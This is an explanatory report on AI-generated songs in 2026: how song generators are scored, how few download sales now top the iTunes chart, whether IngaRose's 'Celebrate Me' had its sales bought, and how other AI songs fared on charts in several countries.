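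Such tests are slow, so developers also use automatic scores. One of the most common, the Fréchet Audio Distance, measures how closely a set of generated songs resembles a set of real ones. A lower score means a closer match. In the YuE comparison, Udio scored best at 1.22 and Suno v4 scored 1.54, although listeners clearly preferred Suno. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite other research that also found only a weak link between this measure and people's musical preferences.

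Newer scores come from software trained on human ratings. Gong and colleagues used one called SongEval to judge musicality, and their own software to measure how well songs matched the requested style and lyrics. Higher is better in each column:

| System | Musicality | Style match | Lyric match |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuE | 2.80 | 26.8 | −4.6 |
| ACE-Step 1.0 | 3.73 | 28.5 | 0.9 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4.67 | 39.1 | 26.3 |
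| Suno v4.5 | 4.51 | 40.5 | 32.7 |
| Suno v5 | 4.62 | 46.8 | 34.2 |

The open systems improved a great deal in about a year. Scoring software rated ACE-Step 1.5 slightly above Suno v5 for musicality, but people who compared the songs blind ranked it between Suno v4.5 and v5. The listeners' ranking is more reliable, because scoring software can pick up irrelevant patterns. One study cited in the tutorial found that scoring models trained on SongEval's data overrate pop music. Suno's lead in following lyrics is more convincing, because a competitor built the measure used to test it. However, the competitor's model had not yet had its extra training on lyrics, so the gap may have narrowed since.

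By September 2026 the difference between open systems and Suno was even smaller. Experts preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5 and were almost evenly split between YuE2 and Suno v5. On an automatic test called SongBench, YuE2 averaged 6.96, the highest score in a comparison that included Suno v6. But these results are for the best of eight attempts at each song. Without that selection, YuE2's SongBench average was 6.73.

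Tests usually measure a system's typical output, but a user can make dozens of versions and release only the best. A hit like "Celebrate Me" may therefore be much better than most of what the same software produces.

### What still goes wrong?

Getting a model to sing lyrics as written remains difficult. *ACE-Step* (2025) named poor adherence to lyrics and styles as a weakness, and the 2026 version still trailed Suno on both. Systems can also add words or mispronounce the ones they are given. Google (2026) advertised better pronunciation and handling of lyric structure when it released its Lyria 3.5 music model in July.

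YuE's main weakness in 2025 was the sound quality of both the voice and the accompaniment, which its developers blamed on the codec. Sound quality has improved quickly since then, and it was a particular strength of YuE2 in expert tests, with an average preference of 58.9%, counting ties, against six commercial systems. Those figures again come from the best of eight attempts.

It is harder to judge how well songs hold together over several minutes. No standard measure separates a well-structured three-minute song from one that sounds plausible at every moment but never develops, so progress on this is difficult to compare between systems.

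Many developers now reward their models for songs that listeners or automatic judges like. This reduces mistakes, but it can also make the songs more alike, because a model may repeat whatever scores well. Suno offers v6-wild alongside its more reliable main model, which suggests that some users want less predictable songs, even if more of them fail.

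## How many sales does an iTunes number one take, and were these bought?

In a quiet week, several hundred to about a thousand downloads a day are probably enough to top the U.S. iTunes chart. That estimate comes from other songs, because nobody seems to have published sales figures for "Celebrate Me". The best comparison is Eddie Dalton, the AI persona that topped the same chart about three weeks earlier. If so few sales are needed, a number one would be cheap to buy. But there is no direct evidence that anyone bought this one, and IngaRose's audience was large enough to account for the sales.

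### What does the iTunes chart measure?

Apple does not publish how it calculates its download chart or how many hours of sales it counts, but the period seems to be short. In 2021 the Christian singer Lauren Daigle released "Hold On to Me" late on a Thursday, and by Friday morning it was number one in the United States, Headline Planet reported. It had overtaken Olivia Rodrigo's "drivers license", one of the biggest hits of that year. A new song could hardly have done this in half a day if Apple had ranked songs by a full week of sales.

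A short period favours songs whose buyers all buy at around the same time. A song that sells 1,000 copies in one day can beat one that sells 300 a day, or 2,100 over the week. Rank also depends on competition, and record companies release most new music on Fridays, so sales that earn first place on a Wednesday may earn only fifth or tenth place two days later.

Little-known singers can therefore reach number one if their fans coordinate their purchases. Headline Planet's *“Long Way” Reaches #1 On US iTunes Sales Chart* reports that Sarahbeth Taite, a singer-songwriter with 173,000 TikTok followers, passed Justin Bieber on the morning of her 23rd birthday. If 1% of those followers had bought the song, they would have bought 1,730 copies.

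A song can top a "global" chart with even fewer sales in the big markets. On 1 July 2026, "Dai Dai" by Shakira and Burna Boy led Kworb's *Worldwide iTunes Song Chart* (2026), although it was tenth on iTunes in the United States and seventh in the United Kingdom. It was first in Belgium, Switzerland, France and Luxembourg.

### How far have download sales fallen?

Most people now stream music, so a song needs far fewer purchases to rank high on a download chart than it once did. The table shows one week of U.S. sales for five songs on Billboard's Digital Song Sales chart.

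| Chart | Song | Copies sold | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | "Please Me", Cardi B and Bruno Mars | 51,000 | 1 |
| 11 July 2020 | "Husavik", Will Ferrell and My Marianne | 8,000 | 16 |
| 4 January 2025 | "All I Want for Christmas Is You", Mariah Carey | 8,000 | 1 |
| 25 January 2025 | "APT.", Rosé and Bruno Mars | 6,000 | 1 |
| 2 May 2026 | "Drop Dead", Olivia Rodrigo | 45,000 | 1 |

The first figure is from Billboard and the second from Dancing Astronaut's *Will Ferrell now has a Billboard-charting song* (2020). The January 2025 figures come from Wikipedia's *List of Billboard Digital Song Sales number ones of 2025*. In the summer of 2020, 8,000 sales earned only 16th place, but by January 2025 they were enough for number one. Stars' fans still buy new singles in large numbers, as Rodrigo's 45,000 sales show. The number of sales needed to reach number one has fallen mainly in the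 weeks between such releases.

British sales are lower still. *Sales Report* (Jones, 2026), a commentary in the trade magazine Music Week, gives figures for 3–9 April, the week before "Celebrate Me" reached the top. "Rein Me In" by Sam Fender and Olivia Dean led the combined chart, which converts streams into equivalent sales, with 60,510 units. Only 822 of those were downloads, about 117 a day. Across all songs, people bought 250,488 singles, 0.8% of the total of 31.3 million units.

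Those 822 downloads show how little the most popular song in the country relied on download sales. Other songs may have sold more downloads that week, so 822 can't be taken as the number needed to top the UK iTunes chart.

### What did Eddie Dalton's number one take?

*AI Generated Singer — Not a Real Person — “Eddie Dalton” Hits Number 1* (Friedman, 2026) reported on 27 March that Dalton had the top song on iTunes and two more in the top ten. The top song was "Another Day Old". The other two were probably "Running to You" and "Cheap Red Wine", because *AI artist controversially tops global music charts with multiple hits* (The New Daily, 2026) listed all three songs in the top five a few days later. By 1 April, "Another Day Old" had been number one for almost a week and a fourth Dalton song had entered the top three, according to *Fake Singer Eddie Dalton’s 4th Single Hits iTunes Top 3*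 (Friedman, 2026).

ARY News' *Eddie Dalton* (2026) has the only detailed sales figures. It cites Luminate data showing that the three songs in the iTunes top ten sold about 6,900 copies and drew 525,000 streams in one week. The sales figure is plausible, but the article does not say which week the data covers or whether it is limited to the United States. The article also seems to rely on other people's reporting, since it credits an unnamed "music industry insider" with a remark about radio that Friedman had published as his own a week earlier.

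Gadget Review later mistakenly described 6,900 as the sales of Dalton's "entire catalog" "since inception". The figure covers three songs for one week. Dalton had other songs on the chart and stayed there for much longer, so the true total must be higher.

The average is simple to work out:

6,900 copies ÷ 3 songs ÷ 7 days ≈ 330 copies per song per day

This average includes two songs that were lower on the chart, so it isn't the number of sales needed for first place. If "Another Day Old" sold the most of the three, it sold between 2,300 and 6,900 copies that week, or about 330 to 990 a day. Its best day was probably above its daily average, and one good day can be enough to top a chart that covers a short period.

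Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas" suggests the number is near the upper end of that range. In March it was selling about 6,000 copies a week, or 860 a day, which Michigan Public's *Sturgill Simpson pulls off an unusual chart feat* (2026) calls "a solid number these days". If those sales held steady and all came from iTunes, "Another Day Old" would have needed more than 6,000 a week to stay ahead of Langley's song. That would leave fewer than 900 sales for Dalton's other two songs, which seems too few for the top five. Some of Langley's sales may have come from other shops, or the Luminate figures may cover a different week.

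Sales vary widely between quiet and busy weeks. Bruce Springsteen sold about 16,000 copies of a song in two days, or 8,000 a day, roughly 24 times the average for Dalton's songs.

### How did Dalton do on the official British charts?

In Britain, "Another Day Old" reached number two on the Official Singles Sales Chart, which counts downloads, CDs and vinyl but not streams. The Daily Mail reported this as second place on the "official UK singles chart", a name most readers would take to mean the combined chart of sales and streams. On 13 April the music business publication Complete Music Update pointed out that the song was not in the combined top 100 or Spotify's daily UK top 200.

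Bella Kay's "iloveitiloveitiloveit", second on the combined chart that week, had 4.1 million Spotify streams in the UK alone. "Another Day Old" had collected 1.73 million worldwide since its release.

"Another Day Old" must have sold fewer than 5,815 copies in Britain in the week it came second on the sales chart. It was absent from the combined chart, where each download counts as one unit and the song at number 75 had 5,815 units, according to Jones. That figure is for the week of 3–9 April, which is almost certainly the week in question.

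Dalton's songs kept selling after the first headlines. On 5 June another of them, "Somewhere Along the Way", rose from 95th to 57th on the UK sales chart in its ninth week there, having earlier peaked at 22nd (Official Charts, 2026). A single round of bulk buying would not produce such a long run, though someone could have kept buying in bulk.

### How much would it cost to buy a number one?

Apple usually charges 99 cents or $1.29 for a song in its U.S. store. At those prices, anyone who wanted to buy as many copies as Dalton sold would pay roughly this:

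| Purchase | At $0.99 | At $1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| One song for a day (330 copies) | $330 | $430 |
| One song for a week (2,300 copies) | $2,280 | $2,970 |
| All three songs for a week (6,900 copies) | $6,830 | $8,900 |

A buyer who owned the recording would get part of the money back. Apple keeps about 30% of the price, so the owner of Dalton's songs could have bought all 6,900 copies for $8,900 and lost about $2,700, plus any fee to the distributor, the company that delivers the songs to stores.

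The buyer would still lose money on every copy, whereas fake streams can earn royalties. Complete Music Update concludes that buying your own downloads only makes sense as a "marketing expense" that "might get you articles on the Mail, Telegraph and Sun websites".

A few thousand dollars is not much for coverage in several national newspapers, so buying the sales makes financial sense. But Apple lets customers download a song again for free once they have bought it, so the buyer would need many accounts or many helpers to make 2,000 purchases. "Celebrate Me" was also number one in five countries, and each has its own store, which generally requires an account and a payment method from that country.

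### How many copies did "Celebrate Me" sell?

Neither Luminate nor anyone else appears to have published a sales figure for the song. The press coverage does not report a position for it on Billboard's Digital Song Sales chart or the UK sales chart. The Billboard charts that would show its peak are dated 25 April (sales from 10 to 16 April) and 2 May (sales from 17 to 23 April).

"Celebrate Me" may have sold more than Dalton's songs, since news reports still had it at number one on Friday 17 April, the day Rodrigo's "Drop Dead" came out.

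Some of the 45,000 copies that Rodrigo sold in the United States that week may have been CDs and vinyl. Jones reports that she sold 3,121 downloads and 4,604 physical copies of the single in the UK that week, so downloads were about 40% of the total. The same share in the United States would mean about 18,000 downloads, or 2,600 a day. If all 45,000 were downloads, the average would be 6,400 a day. Fans tend to buy on the first day, so Friday's figure was probably higher than either average.

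For "Celebrate Me" to stay ahead of that for even part of the day, it may have had to sell thousands of copies. But the reporters may instead have looked at the chart before Rodrigo's sales showed up, or Apple may give more weight to the previous day's sales than Daigle's quick rise suggests. This evidence is too weak to support an estimate.

### Did enough people want the song?

IngaRose had plenty of potential buyers. Besides the more than 300,000 TikTok videos, the act had 942,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in April, compared with nearly 485,000 for Dalton in the middle of that month.

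Only a small share of these people needed to buy "Celebrate Me" for it to reach number one. If one Spotify listener in 400 had bought it, it would have sold about 2,400 copies, slightly more than the average Dalton song sold in its week. One buyer for every hundred TikTok videos would have meant another 3,000 sales. The real share would have to be higher, because these listeners live in many countries and would not all have bought the song in the same week, but still small.

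The song's gradual rise also points to real demand. It "climbed steadily through early April", according to giacomo.mov, as a song probably would if people were discovering it from each other's videos. Someone paying for a high position would have less reason to wait two weeks, although a careful buyer might prefer a gradual rise because it looks more natural.

IngaRose still had 1.1 million monthly listeners in August and had reached at least 23 million streams. That averages about 160,000 streams a day over the roughly 20 weeks since "Celebrate Me" came out, compared with 75,000 a day for Dalton's three songs in their reported week. Buying downloads would not have kept people listening that long unless many of them liked the music.

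IngaRose had five songs in the U.S. top 100, which is consistent with real demand, since people who discover a singer through one song often buy others. It would also be slightly odd to pay for all five places, because a song at number 80 gets no press coverage by itself. But having five songs in the top 100 at once could get coverage, so a buyer might have thought it worth paying for.

There is also some evidence that the sales were bought. IngaRose's audience was large for a new act but small for the singer of a number one hit. ccunning, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, checked Apple Music's U.S. top 100 soon after that Friday, apparently mistaking it for the iTunes chart, and could not find IngaRose. Some of the TikTok and Spotify activity could also be fake, since people sell plays and followers on both services, although no report has shown that anyone bought them for IngaRose.

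A song can do well on iTunes and poorly on streaming charts without any cheating, if the people who like it tend to buy music. Dalton's songs had about 76 streams for every copy sold, whereas Rodrigo's single had about 620. That might be because Dalton, who sounds like an old soul singer and had 230,000 followers on Facebook, drew an older audience that grew up buying records. Bulk buying would also lower the ratio. Nobody can calculate the ratio for IngaRose without a sales figure.

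### Did someone buy its way to the top?

The suspicion that sales were bought began with Dalton. On 1 April Friedman asked whether fans were really downloading the songs and wrote, "I'm beginning to wonder if iTunes isn't being conned." His reason was that the songs had no "traction from streaming at all". The Luminate figures do not support that claim. Half a million streams in a week is a real audience for an unknown singer, though far too few for the main charts.

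Two weeks later Friedman's headline about IngaRose presented the manipulation as a fact, and by November he was calling the chart "easily manipulated" in *Number 1 on iTunes* (Friedman, 2026), an article about another Suno song that reached the top. None of these articles includes sales records, a witness or an account of how anyone manipulated the chart. The later articles state the claim more firmly than the first, but they contain no new evidence of bulk buying.

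Complete Music Update is more careful. It says that Dalton reached number two in Britain partly because a high position on the sales chart no longer takes "massive numbers", and "possibly because someone gamed the system". It offers no proof of gaming either.

Friedman is right that the chart is open to abuse. A few thousand dollars could probably buy a high place in a quiet week, and whoever runs IngaRose had a motive, since the Instagram account offers songs to other singers and a number one is good advertising. But a few hundred fans a day can also take a song to number one legitimately, so an unfamiliar name there is much weaker evidence of cheating than it would have been when the top song sold 50,000 copies a week.

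Bulk buying could also have played a smaller part. Someone might have bought a few hundred copies to lift a song that was already popular on TikTok, and ordinary buyers might have bought the rest. The public evidence can't rule this out, but purchases by the song's owner are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they would not have produced the TikTok videos or the audience in August.

### Did publicity feed on itself?

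A high chart position can bring in more buyers, because some people who see the song on the chart or in the news buy it out of curiosity. Those purchases then help keep it high on the chart. ARY News describes this as a "self-reinforcing loop of credibility and downloads", helped by recommendations from online services.

Dalton's rise fits this pattern. Friedman first wrote about the act on 27 March, The New Daily covered it on 31 March, and by 1 April a fourth song was in the top three. Dalton then reached second place on the UK sales chart in the next full chart week. The coverage can't have caused the original number one, which had already happened when Friedman reported it, but it may have helped the later songs.

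For "Celebrate Me", too, Friedman's article and the Pop Base post came too late to explain how the song reached the top, but they could help explain why it was still there on Friday and why other IngaRose songs had joined it on the chart. Earlier coverage of Dalton may have made reporters quicker to notice a second AI singer.

TikTok works in a similar way and started earlier. Each video introduces the song to new people, some of whom make their own. The resulting demand is still real, even if the first few videos were advertising by whoever runs the act. A record company would also promote a new single with paid videos.

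Bette Midler's attack in August drew attention again. Some of the 1.1 million monthly listeners that month may have come because of the argument, which weakens the figure as evidence of lasting popularity.

TikTok most likely led enough real people to buy the song to take it to number one in a slow week, and news coverage then likely brought in more buyers.

### Which records would settle it?

Several companies have data that would answer part of the question:

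- **Luminate** could show how many copies the song sold each day. A steady rise alongside the TikTok trend would suggest ordinary buyers, while a sudden jump with no matching rise in streams would be suspicious.
- **The distributor** that delivered the song to Apple would normally have sales reports for each country. Whoever runs IngaRose could publish them, which would show how many copies sold but not who bought them.
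- **TikTok and Spotify** could say whether real people made the videos and played the songs.
- **Apple** has the purchase records. These would show how many different accounts bought the song, whether many of them shared a payment card or had been set up that week, and whether the same accounts also bought the other IngaRose songs.

Apple's records matter most because only they could show directly whether thousands of people each bought one copy or a few people bought thousands.

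## How does it compare with other AI songs that reached the charts?

Other AI songs topped charts before "Celebrate Me", and some have been more popular. AI-generated songs led several Billboard download charts in 2025, and the AI persona Eddie Dalton topped iTunes about three weeks before IngaRose did. Later in 2026, songs with AI vocals, or vocals that some listeners suspected were AI, did well on charts that count listening, which takes a much larger audience than topping a download chart.

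The table orders the chart positions by how much buying or listening they required, from least to most. The order is approximate because the countries differ in size and most charts do not publish the totals behind each position. The first five are especially close.

| Song and act | Date | Chart | What it counts | Peak | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the Lamp on, Lord", Arthur Hayes | July 2026 | iTunes | Recent downloads | 1 | Reportedly the singer; the rest is unknown |
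| "Tell Me, How Is Heaven?", May the Lord Studio | November 2026 | iTunes | Recent downloads | 1 | Reportedly a Suno recording; lyrics unknown |
| "Celebrate Me", IngaRose | April 2026 | iTunes, five countries | Recent downloads | 1 | Almost certainly the voice; lyrics reportedly human |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?", Xania Monet | 2025 | R&B Digital Song Sales | A week of U.S. downloads in one genre | 1 | Music and voice; lyrics human |
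| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | November 2025 | Country Digital Song Sales | A week of U.S. downloads in one genre | 1 | Voice and probably the music; lyrics unknown |
| "Like a Prayer", Josh Fawaz | June 2026 | Radio Monitor Hot 100, Australia | Radio plays | 1 | Vocals and drums |
| "Chervonyi mak" | 2026 | Apple Music year-end list, Ukraine | A year of streams on one service | 1 | Female vocal only |
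| "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?", MEOMURU | November 2026 | Melon Top 100, South Korea | Streams and downloads on one service | 1 | Melody, arrangement and vocals |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | Summer 2026 | Billboard Hot 100 | U.S. streams, radio and sales | 58 | Probably most of the recording; he disputes this |
| "Movin' To The Sun", Hugel | August 2026 | UK Official Singles Chart | UK streams and sales | 4 or higher | Possibly the vocal; unproven |

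### The download hits of 2025

Xania Monet is an AI persona whose creator, unlike IngaRose's, has come forward. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, told CBS Mornings in November 2025 that she writes "100%" of the lyrics. She also showed the interviewer how she enters prompts in Suno until she is happy with the track, Simpson reports in *Xania is an extension of me*. IngaRose's profiles describe much the same division of work, though nobody has demonstrated it on television.

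Monet's "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B download chart, R&B Digital Song Sales, according to Moderelli's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* (2025). Monet also appeared on Hot R&B Songs and Hot Gospel Songs, which combine sales with streams and radio play. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Shuts Down Claims That AI Was Used for Rubberz* adds that Monet was the first AI artist on Billboard's radio rankings. Fans alone can push a song up a download chart, but it gets on the radio only if stations choose to play it.

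Jones also signed a deal with Hallwood Media, a company run by a former president of Geffen Records. Moderelli calls the deal "multimillion-dollar." The amount is often given as $3 million, but that figure is less certain than the deal itself.

Breaking Rust is a gravel-voiced country singer who exists only in AI-generated pictures and recordings. Its song "Walk My Walk" was number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in the week of 8 November 2025, according to CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025). The credited songwriter is Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, whom Moderelli could trace only to another project, Defbeatsai. Billboard described the act as an "AI-assisted country band", according to heise online's *Walk My Walk*. But no human singer or musician has come forward, so "AI-generated" describes the recording better, even if a person wrote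 the lyrics.

A song needs only "a few thousand purchases" to lead the country download chart, according to a Time article quoted in The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*. Time could not find "Walk My Walk" on the daily country charts of Spotify or Apple Music. Morgan Wallen's "I Got Better" led Hot Country Songs, the genre's combined chart, according to Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now*.

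"Walk My Walk" still had a real audience on Spotify, where it drew more than three million streams in under a month and topped the Viral 50 in the United States, as Townsend reported in *AI-generated track hits number one in Billboard US singles chart* (2025). The Viral 50 reflects how fast a song is spreading, so a new song can lead it with far fewer plays than an established hit has.

CFJC Today reported that Breaking Rust had 2.3 million monthly Spotify listeners, more than twice the 942,000 that IngaRose had in April. Yet Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" only reached the top 10 of the all-genre iTunes chart, while "Celebrate Me" reached number one. Because the act with fewer listeners charted higher, IngaRose's number one does not show that AI music had become more popular since November.

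### Two more iTunes number ones

Another AI song, "Leave the Lamp on, Lord", was number one on iTunes on 23 July 2026, according to a headline in the *AI Archives* of Friedman's site, Showbiz411. The song is credited to Arthur Hayes, whom the site calls a "fake singer". The headline also uses the name Gravel & Grace for the act but doesn't identify its maker. The site identifies only the singer as artificial, so a person could have written the song.

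"Tell Me, How Is Heaven?", a Christian rock song about grief, was number one on 2 November. It is credited to May the Lord Studio, and Friedman wrote that its makers used Suno. He did not say how he knew this or who wrote the lyrics. He thought the voice sounded like a cross between Bonnie Tyler and Stevie Nicks.

The song came out in July and took around four months to reach the top, compared with a little over two weeks for "Celebrate Me". In that time, its video drew 2.6 million YouTube views and the act's Instagram page gained 360,000 followers, more than the 228,000 Friedman had counted for IngaRose. The song therefore seems to have found its buyers gradually, although views and followers can be fake.

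### Number one on the radio, 67th on the singles chart

Josh Fawaz's dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" came out on 14 April, two days before Friedman's article about IngaRose. It was the most-played song on Australian radio for a week in June but never rose above 67th on the country's singles chart, according to *Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash* (Jenke, 2026).

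The gap is so large because a few programmers can decide what millions of people hear. In one week in July, stations played the track 2,745 times. On weekdays between 6am and 6pm, it made up 36% of the Australian music on KIIS Sydney. Australian stations have quotas for local music, which may have made a familiar tune by an Australian producer especially useful to them.

The original credits did not mention AI. After a public argument about the song, the album version credited generative AI for vocals and drums. People wrote the song in the 1980s, and the credits also list humans on synthesiser and drums, so the software's main contribution was probably the voice.

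### How much of "Rubberz" did AI make?

"Rubberz" is a 1980s-style synth-pop song by Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper from the group Shoreline Mafia. He released it on 5 June 2026, and XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* reported that listeners immediately doubted the voice was his. He denied using AI. The song reached number 58 on the Hot 100, which Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* calls a first for an AI record.

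The evidence against him built up over the summer. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) describes most of it:

- The producer Medasin showed that Treblo, a song generator formerly called Sonauto, could easily imitate the vocal and tended to produce similar lyrics.
- One early snippet of the song had "Sonauto" in its filename.
- Fenix Flexin posted the song's stems as proof that he and his producer had made it. Medasin then showed that software can extract stems from any finished track, and the rapper eventually deleted his video.
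- Treblo released a tool for detecting its own output, which judged the song "Very likely Treblo".

Treblo says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. The company benefits from being linked to a hit, so the figure would be more convincing from an independent source. But even if the error rate were much higher, the tool would be unlikely to wrongly flag a particular song that people already suspected for other reasons.

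In August, Fenix Flexin changed his position. He wrote on Instagram that he "never said I didn’t use AI" and that AI had nothing to do with the "recording process", according to The Verge's *Fenix Flexin isn’t even denying using AI to make ‘Rubberz’ anymore*. In *Fenix Flexin Admits AI Helped Create Viral Hit “RUBBERZ” After Earlier Denials* (2026), Ratings Game Music took him to mean that AI helped create the song but not record it.

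That would be possible if he had generated a song and then sung it himself. But Stereogum ran the detector on the song's SoundCloud file, so if the tool works, the recording itself contains Treblo's audio. "Rubberz" is therefore probably AI-generated, although he may have written or edited some of the words.

Whether it was the first AI song on the Hot 100 depends on what counts as an AI song. No earlier entry seems to have been made mainly with an AI generator. But AI-assisted songs could have charted earlier without anyone noticing, since AI features are now part of ordinary studio software. Stereogum mentions a Charli XCX track made with an AI plug-in.

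### Is "Movin' To The Sun" an AI song?

This house track has by far the largest known audience of the songs here, and the weakest evidence that AI was used. The French DJ Hugel released it on 22 May with the songwriter Imael Angel and Ultra Naté, the American singer known for the 1997 club hit "Free". By late October it had 207 million Spotify plays and had spent weeks in the German top 10, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Housemusik in den Charts* (2026). That is about 1.3 million plays a day, roughly eight times the daily average for all of IngaRose's music up to August.

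In Britain, "Movin' to the Sun" reached number four on the Official Singles Chart and topped the sales and download charts, RouteNote's *What Genre Is “Movin’ to the Sun”?* reported in August. Songfacts' *Movin' To The Sun* gives a peak of number two but does not say in which country. Official Charts lists the song for 13 weeks on the UK sales chart.

The German newspaper's case that the song is AI-generated rests partly on the voice, which it describes as slightly tinny, with a hiss and unusually sharp S sounds. It also cites the simple lyrics, which describe moving towards the sun and repeat a nearly meaningless phrase in the chorus. Neither is strong evidence, because heavy vocal effects can produce similar flaws and people wrote simple, repetitive dance lyrics long before song generators existed.

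Other accounts credit only people. Songfacts says that Angel wrote the lyrics and shared the vocals with Ultra Naté, and Liendo (2026), in *Hugel showcases new single “movin’ to the sun”*, credits Ultra Naté's "timeless voice". These accounts probably draw on publicity for the song, so they do not settle the matter either.

In *Hugel, Imael Angel & Ultra Naté* (Ockey, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a panel of critics reviewed "Movin' To The Sun", and most of them took the voice to be Ultra Naté's. One joked that she lifted the song above "Promptin’ to the Suno", but the joke still credits her with the performance. A good imitation might have fooled the critics, but without an admission, a detector result or project files, it is too early to count the song as an AI hit.

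### Number ones in South Korea and Ukraine

The clearest case of an AI-generated song with a mass audience is "Did You Dream of Being an Adult?" from South Korea. In mid-November it spent three consecutive days at number one on the Top 100 of Melon, a major music service. The Korea Daily's *AI music — '0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026) calls the act, MEOMURU, an "AI musician" and describes the song as the first Melon number one with both composition and vocals entirely by AI.

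Two experienced ballad producers, Lee Seok-min and Choi Sung-hyuk, made the song. They planned the lyrics and overall direction, and used AI for the melody, arrangement and vocals. The song first spread as background music in short videos and then topped YouTube's daily music video chart. On Melon it ranked above new releases by idol groups, whose organised fans often push their songs up the charts.

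The producers currently receive no songwriting royalties for it, not even for the lyrics, because South Korea's main copyright society does not register music made with AI. U.S. copyright would normally cover the lyrics.

In Ukraine, "Chervonyi mak" ("Red Poppy") topped Apple Music's list of the country's most popular songs of 2026. A short burst of interest is less likely to put a song at the top of a year-end list than at the top of a daily chart, though one streaming service in Ukraine has a much smaller audience than the whole U.S. market. Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", which has no AI singer, topped Apple's global list, according to the Associated Press' *Apple Replay is here* (2026).

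Only the female vocal in "Chervonyi mak" is AI-generated. Oleksandr Plisakin wrote the words and music, and Dmytro Leliuk sang the male part, according to Bagnet's *Українці вивели на вершину Apple Music пісню зі згенерованим ШІ вокалом*. The song is therefore AI-assisted and quite different from "Celebrate Me", in which no human voice is known to appear. The AI vocal drew widespread criticism in Ukraine, but people evidently kept playing the song.

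### Was "Celebrate Me" a first or a turning point?

Pulse Nigeria called the song's success "a new milestone" but acknowledged that AI songs had already done well on Billboard's genre charts in 2025. Dalton had also already topped iTunes with an AI song. "Celebrate Me" led iTunes in five countries, while Billboard's genre charts cover only the U.S., so its success was wider, but not a new kind of success.

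Monet very probably topped a U.S. chart before "Walk My Walk" did. Moderelli, writing while "Walk My Walk" was number one, listed Monet's R&B number one among earlier successes. Heise online, however, presents "Walk My Walk" as the first AI song to top a U.S. ranking, and in Semancik's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025), the music industry academic Josh Antonuccio also treats an AI number one on any Billboard chart as something new.

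Other AI music also charted that autumn. Solomon Ray, an AI soul singer, had the number one album on iTunes' Christian and gospel chart and the top two songs on Billboard's gospel download chart, according to Nightingale's *Christian artists slam AI 'soul singer'*. Musicology Now reported that "We Are Charlie Kirk", a song credited to the mysterious artist Spalexma, led Spotify's global Viral 50. The German broadcaster DW covered the trend on 29 November 2025 in *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts*.

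AI songs had already succeeded on streaming services before "Celebrate Me" topped the iTunes download chart in April. An AI-generated Swedish song credited to Jacub led Spotify's chart in Sweden in January. The dance track "I Run" by HAVEN. used AI to make the producer's own voice sound female. Takedown notices kept it off the U.S. and UK charts in late 2025, according to Mixmag Asia, and HAVEN. then released a version with a human singer.

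It is hard to show that "Celebrate Me" was a turning point that influenced what came next. Fawaz released "Like a Prayer" before the IngaRose story broke, and Hugel was already playing "Movin' To The Sun" at the Coachella festival in April. None of the reports on "Rubberz" or MEOMURU traces the idea to IngaRose.

"Rubberz" has a better claim to have influenced other artists. Defector reports that the rapper Tyga later released an album of AI-generated 1980s-style pop and openly acknowledged using AI. Its reviewer also heard an imitation of "Rubberz" in a track by Future that apparently used no AI. The resemblance may instead come from all three artists following the same fashion on TikTok.

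### Why did some AI songs go beyond the sales charts?

"Celebrate Me", "Rubberz" and the MEOMURU ballad all spread through short clips, so viral videos alone cannot explain their different chart results. The songs seem to have differed in how many viewers went on to play the whole song repeatedly, which helps on a combined chart but not on a download chart.

Better software is not an obvious explanation either. "Rubberz" was apparently made with Treblo, a much less prominent generator than Suno, so using the leading product was not essential. The timing fits gradual improvement in the technology, but no one has compared the songs in a way that separates the effects of sound quality from those of promotion or luck.

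The songs differ more noticeably in who made them. Monet, Breaking Rust, IngaRose, Hayes and May the Lord Studio are AI personas or anonymous projects. Fenix Flexin and Hugel already had careers, and MEOMURU's producers had worked with mainstream artists. Established artists and producers have fans, contacts and experience in choosing songs that will sell, which all help to get a song onto radio and playlists. A known performer's name may also stop listeners from wondering whether the voice is real.

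Most of the download hits were country, gospel or soul, genres whose older listeners may still be used to buying songs. But the bigger hits include synth-pop and house, which suit clubs and short videos.

These patterns come from only about a dozen songs, and press interest affects which ones become known. Unlike a persona with AI-generated photographs, which is easy to spot, a single generated vocal in a conventional release may never attract attention. According to Moderelli, Billboard warned in November 2025 that its count of six charting AI songs could be too low for this reason. If hidden AI use is common, AI songs may have reached the combined charts well before "Rubberz".

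## Can listeners tell, and do they mind?

Most people cannot reliably hear whether a song is AI-generated. In controlled tests they do about as well as chance, or somewhat better when they can compare two similar songs. Learning that AI made a song tends to lower their opinion of it a little, though several experiments found no clear effect. There is less evidence on whether knowing this changes what they play or buy, and it is mixed.

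### What does the 97% figure mean?

The best-known figure comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer from 6 to 10 October 2025. It covered 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. They listened to three tracks, two AI-generated and one human, and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% had failed. DW and other outlets reported that 97% could not tell AI music from human music.

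Deezer's announcement does not explain what counted as failing. The most likely rule is that people had to judge all three tracks correctly, so someone who got two right would fail along with someone who got none. People who tossed a coin for each track would pass only one time in eight:

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

If participants guessed at random without listening, 87.5% of them would fail. The 97% figure is the share who made at least one mistake, not the chance of misjudging any one song. If everyone who failed had made only one mistake, participants would have judged about two thirds of the tracks correctly.

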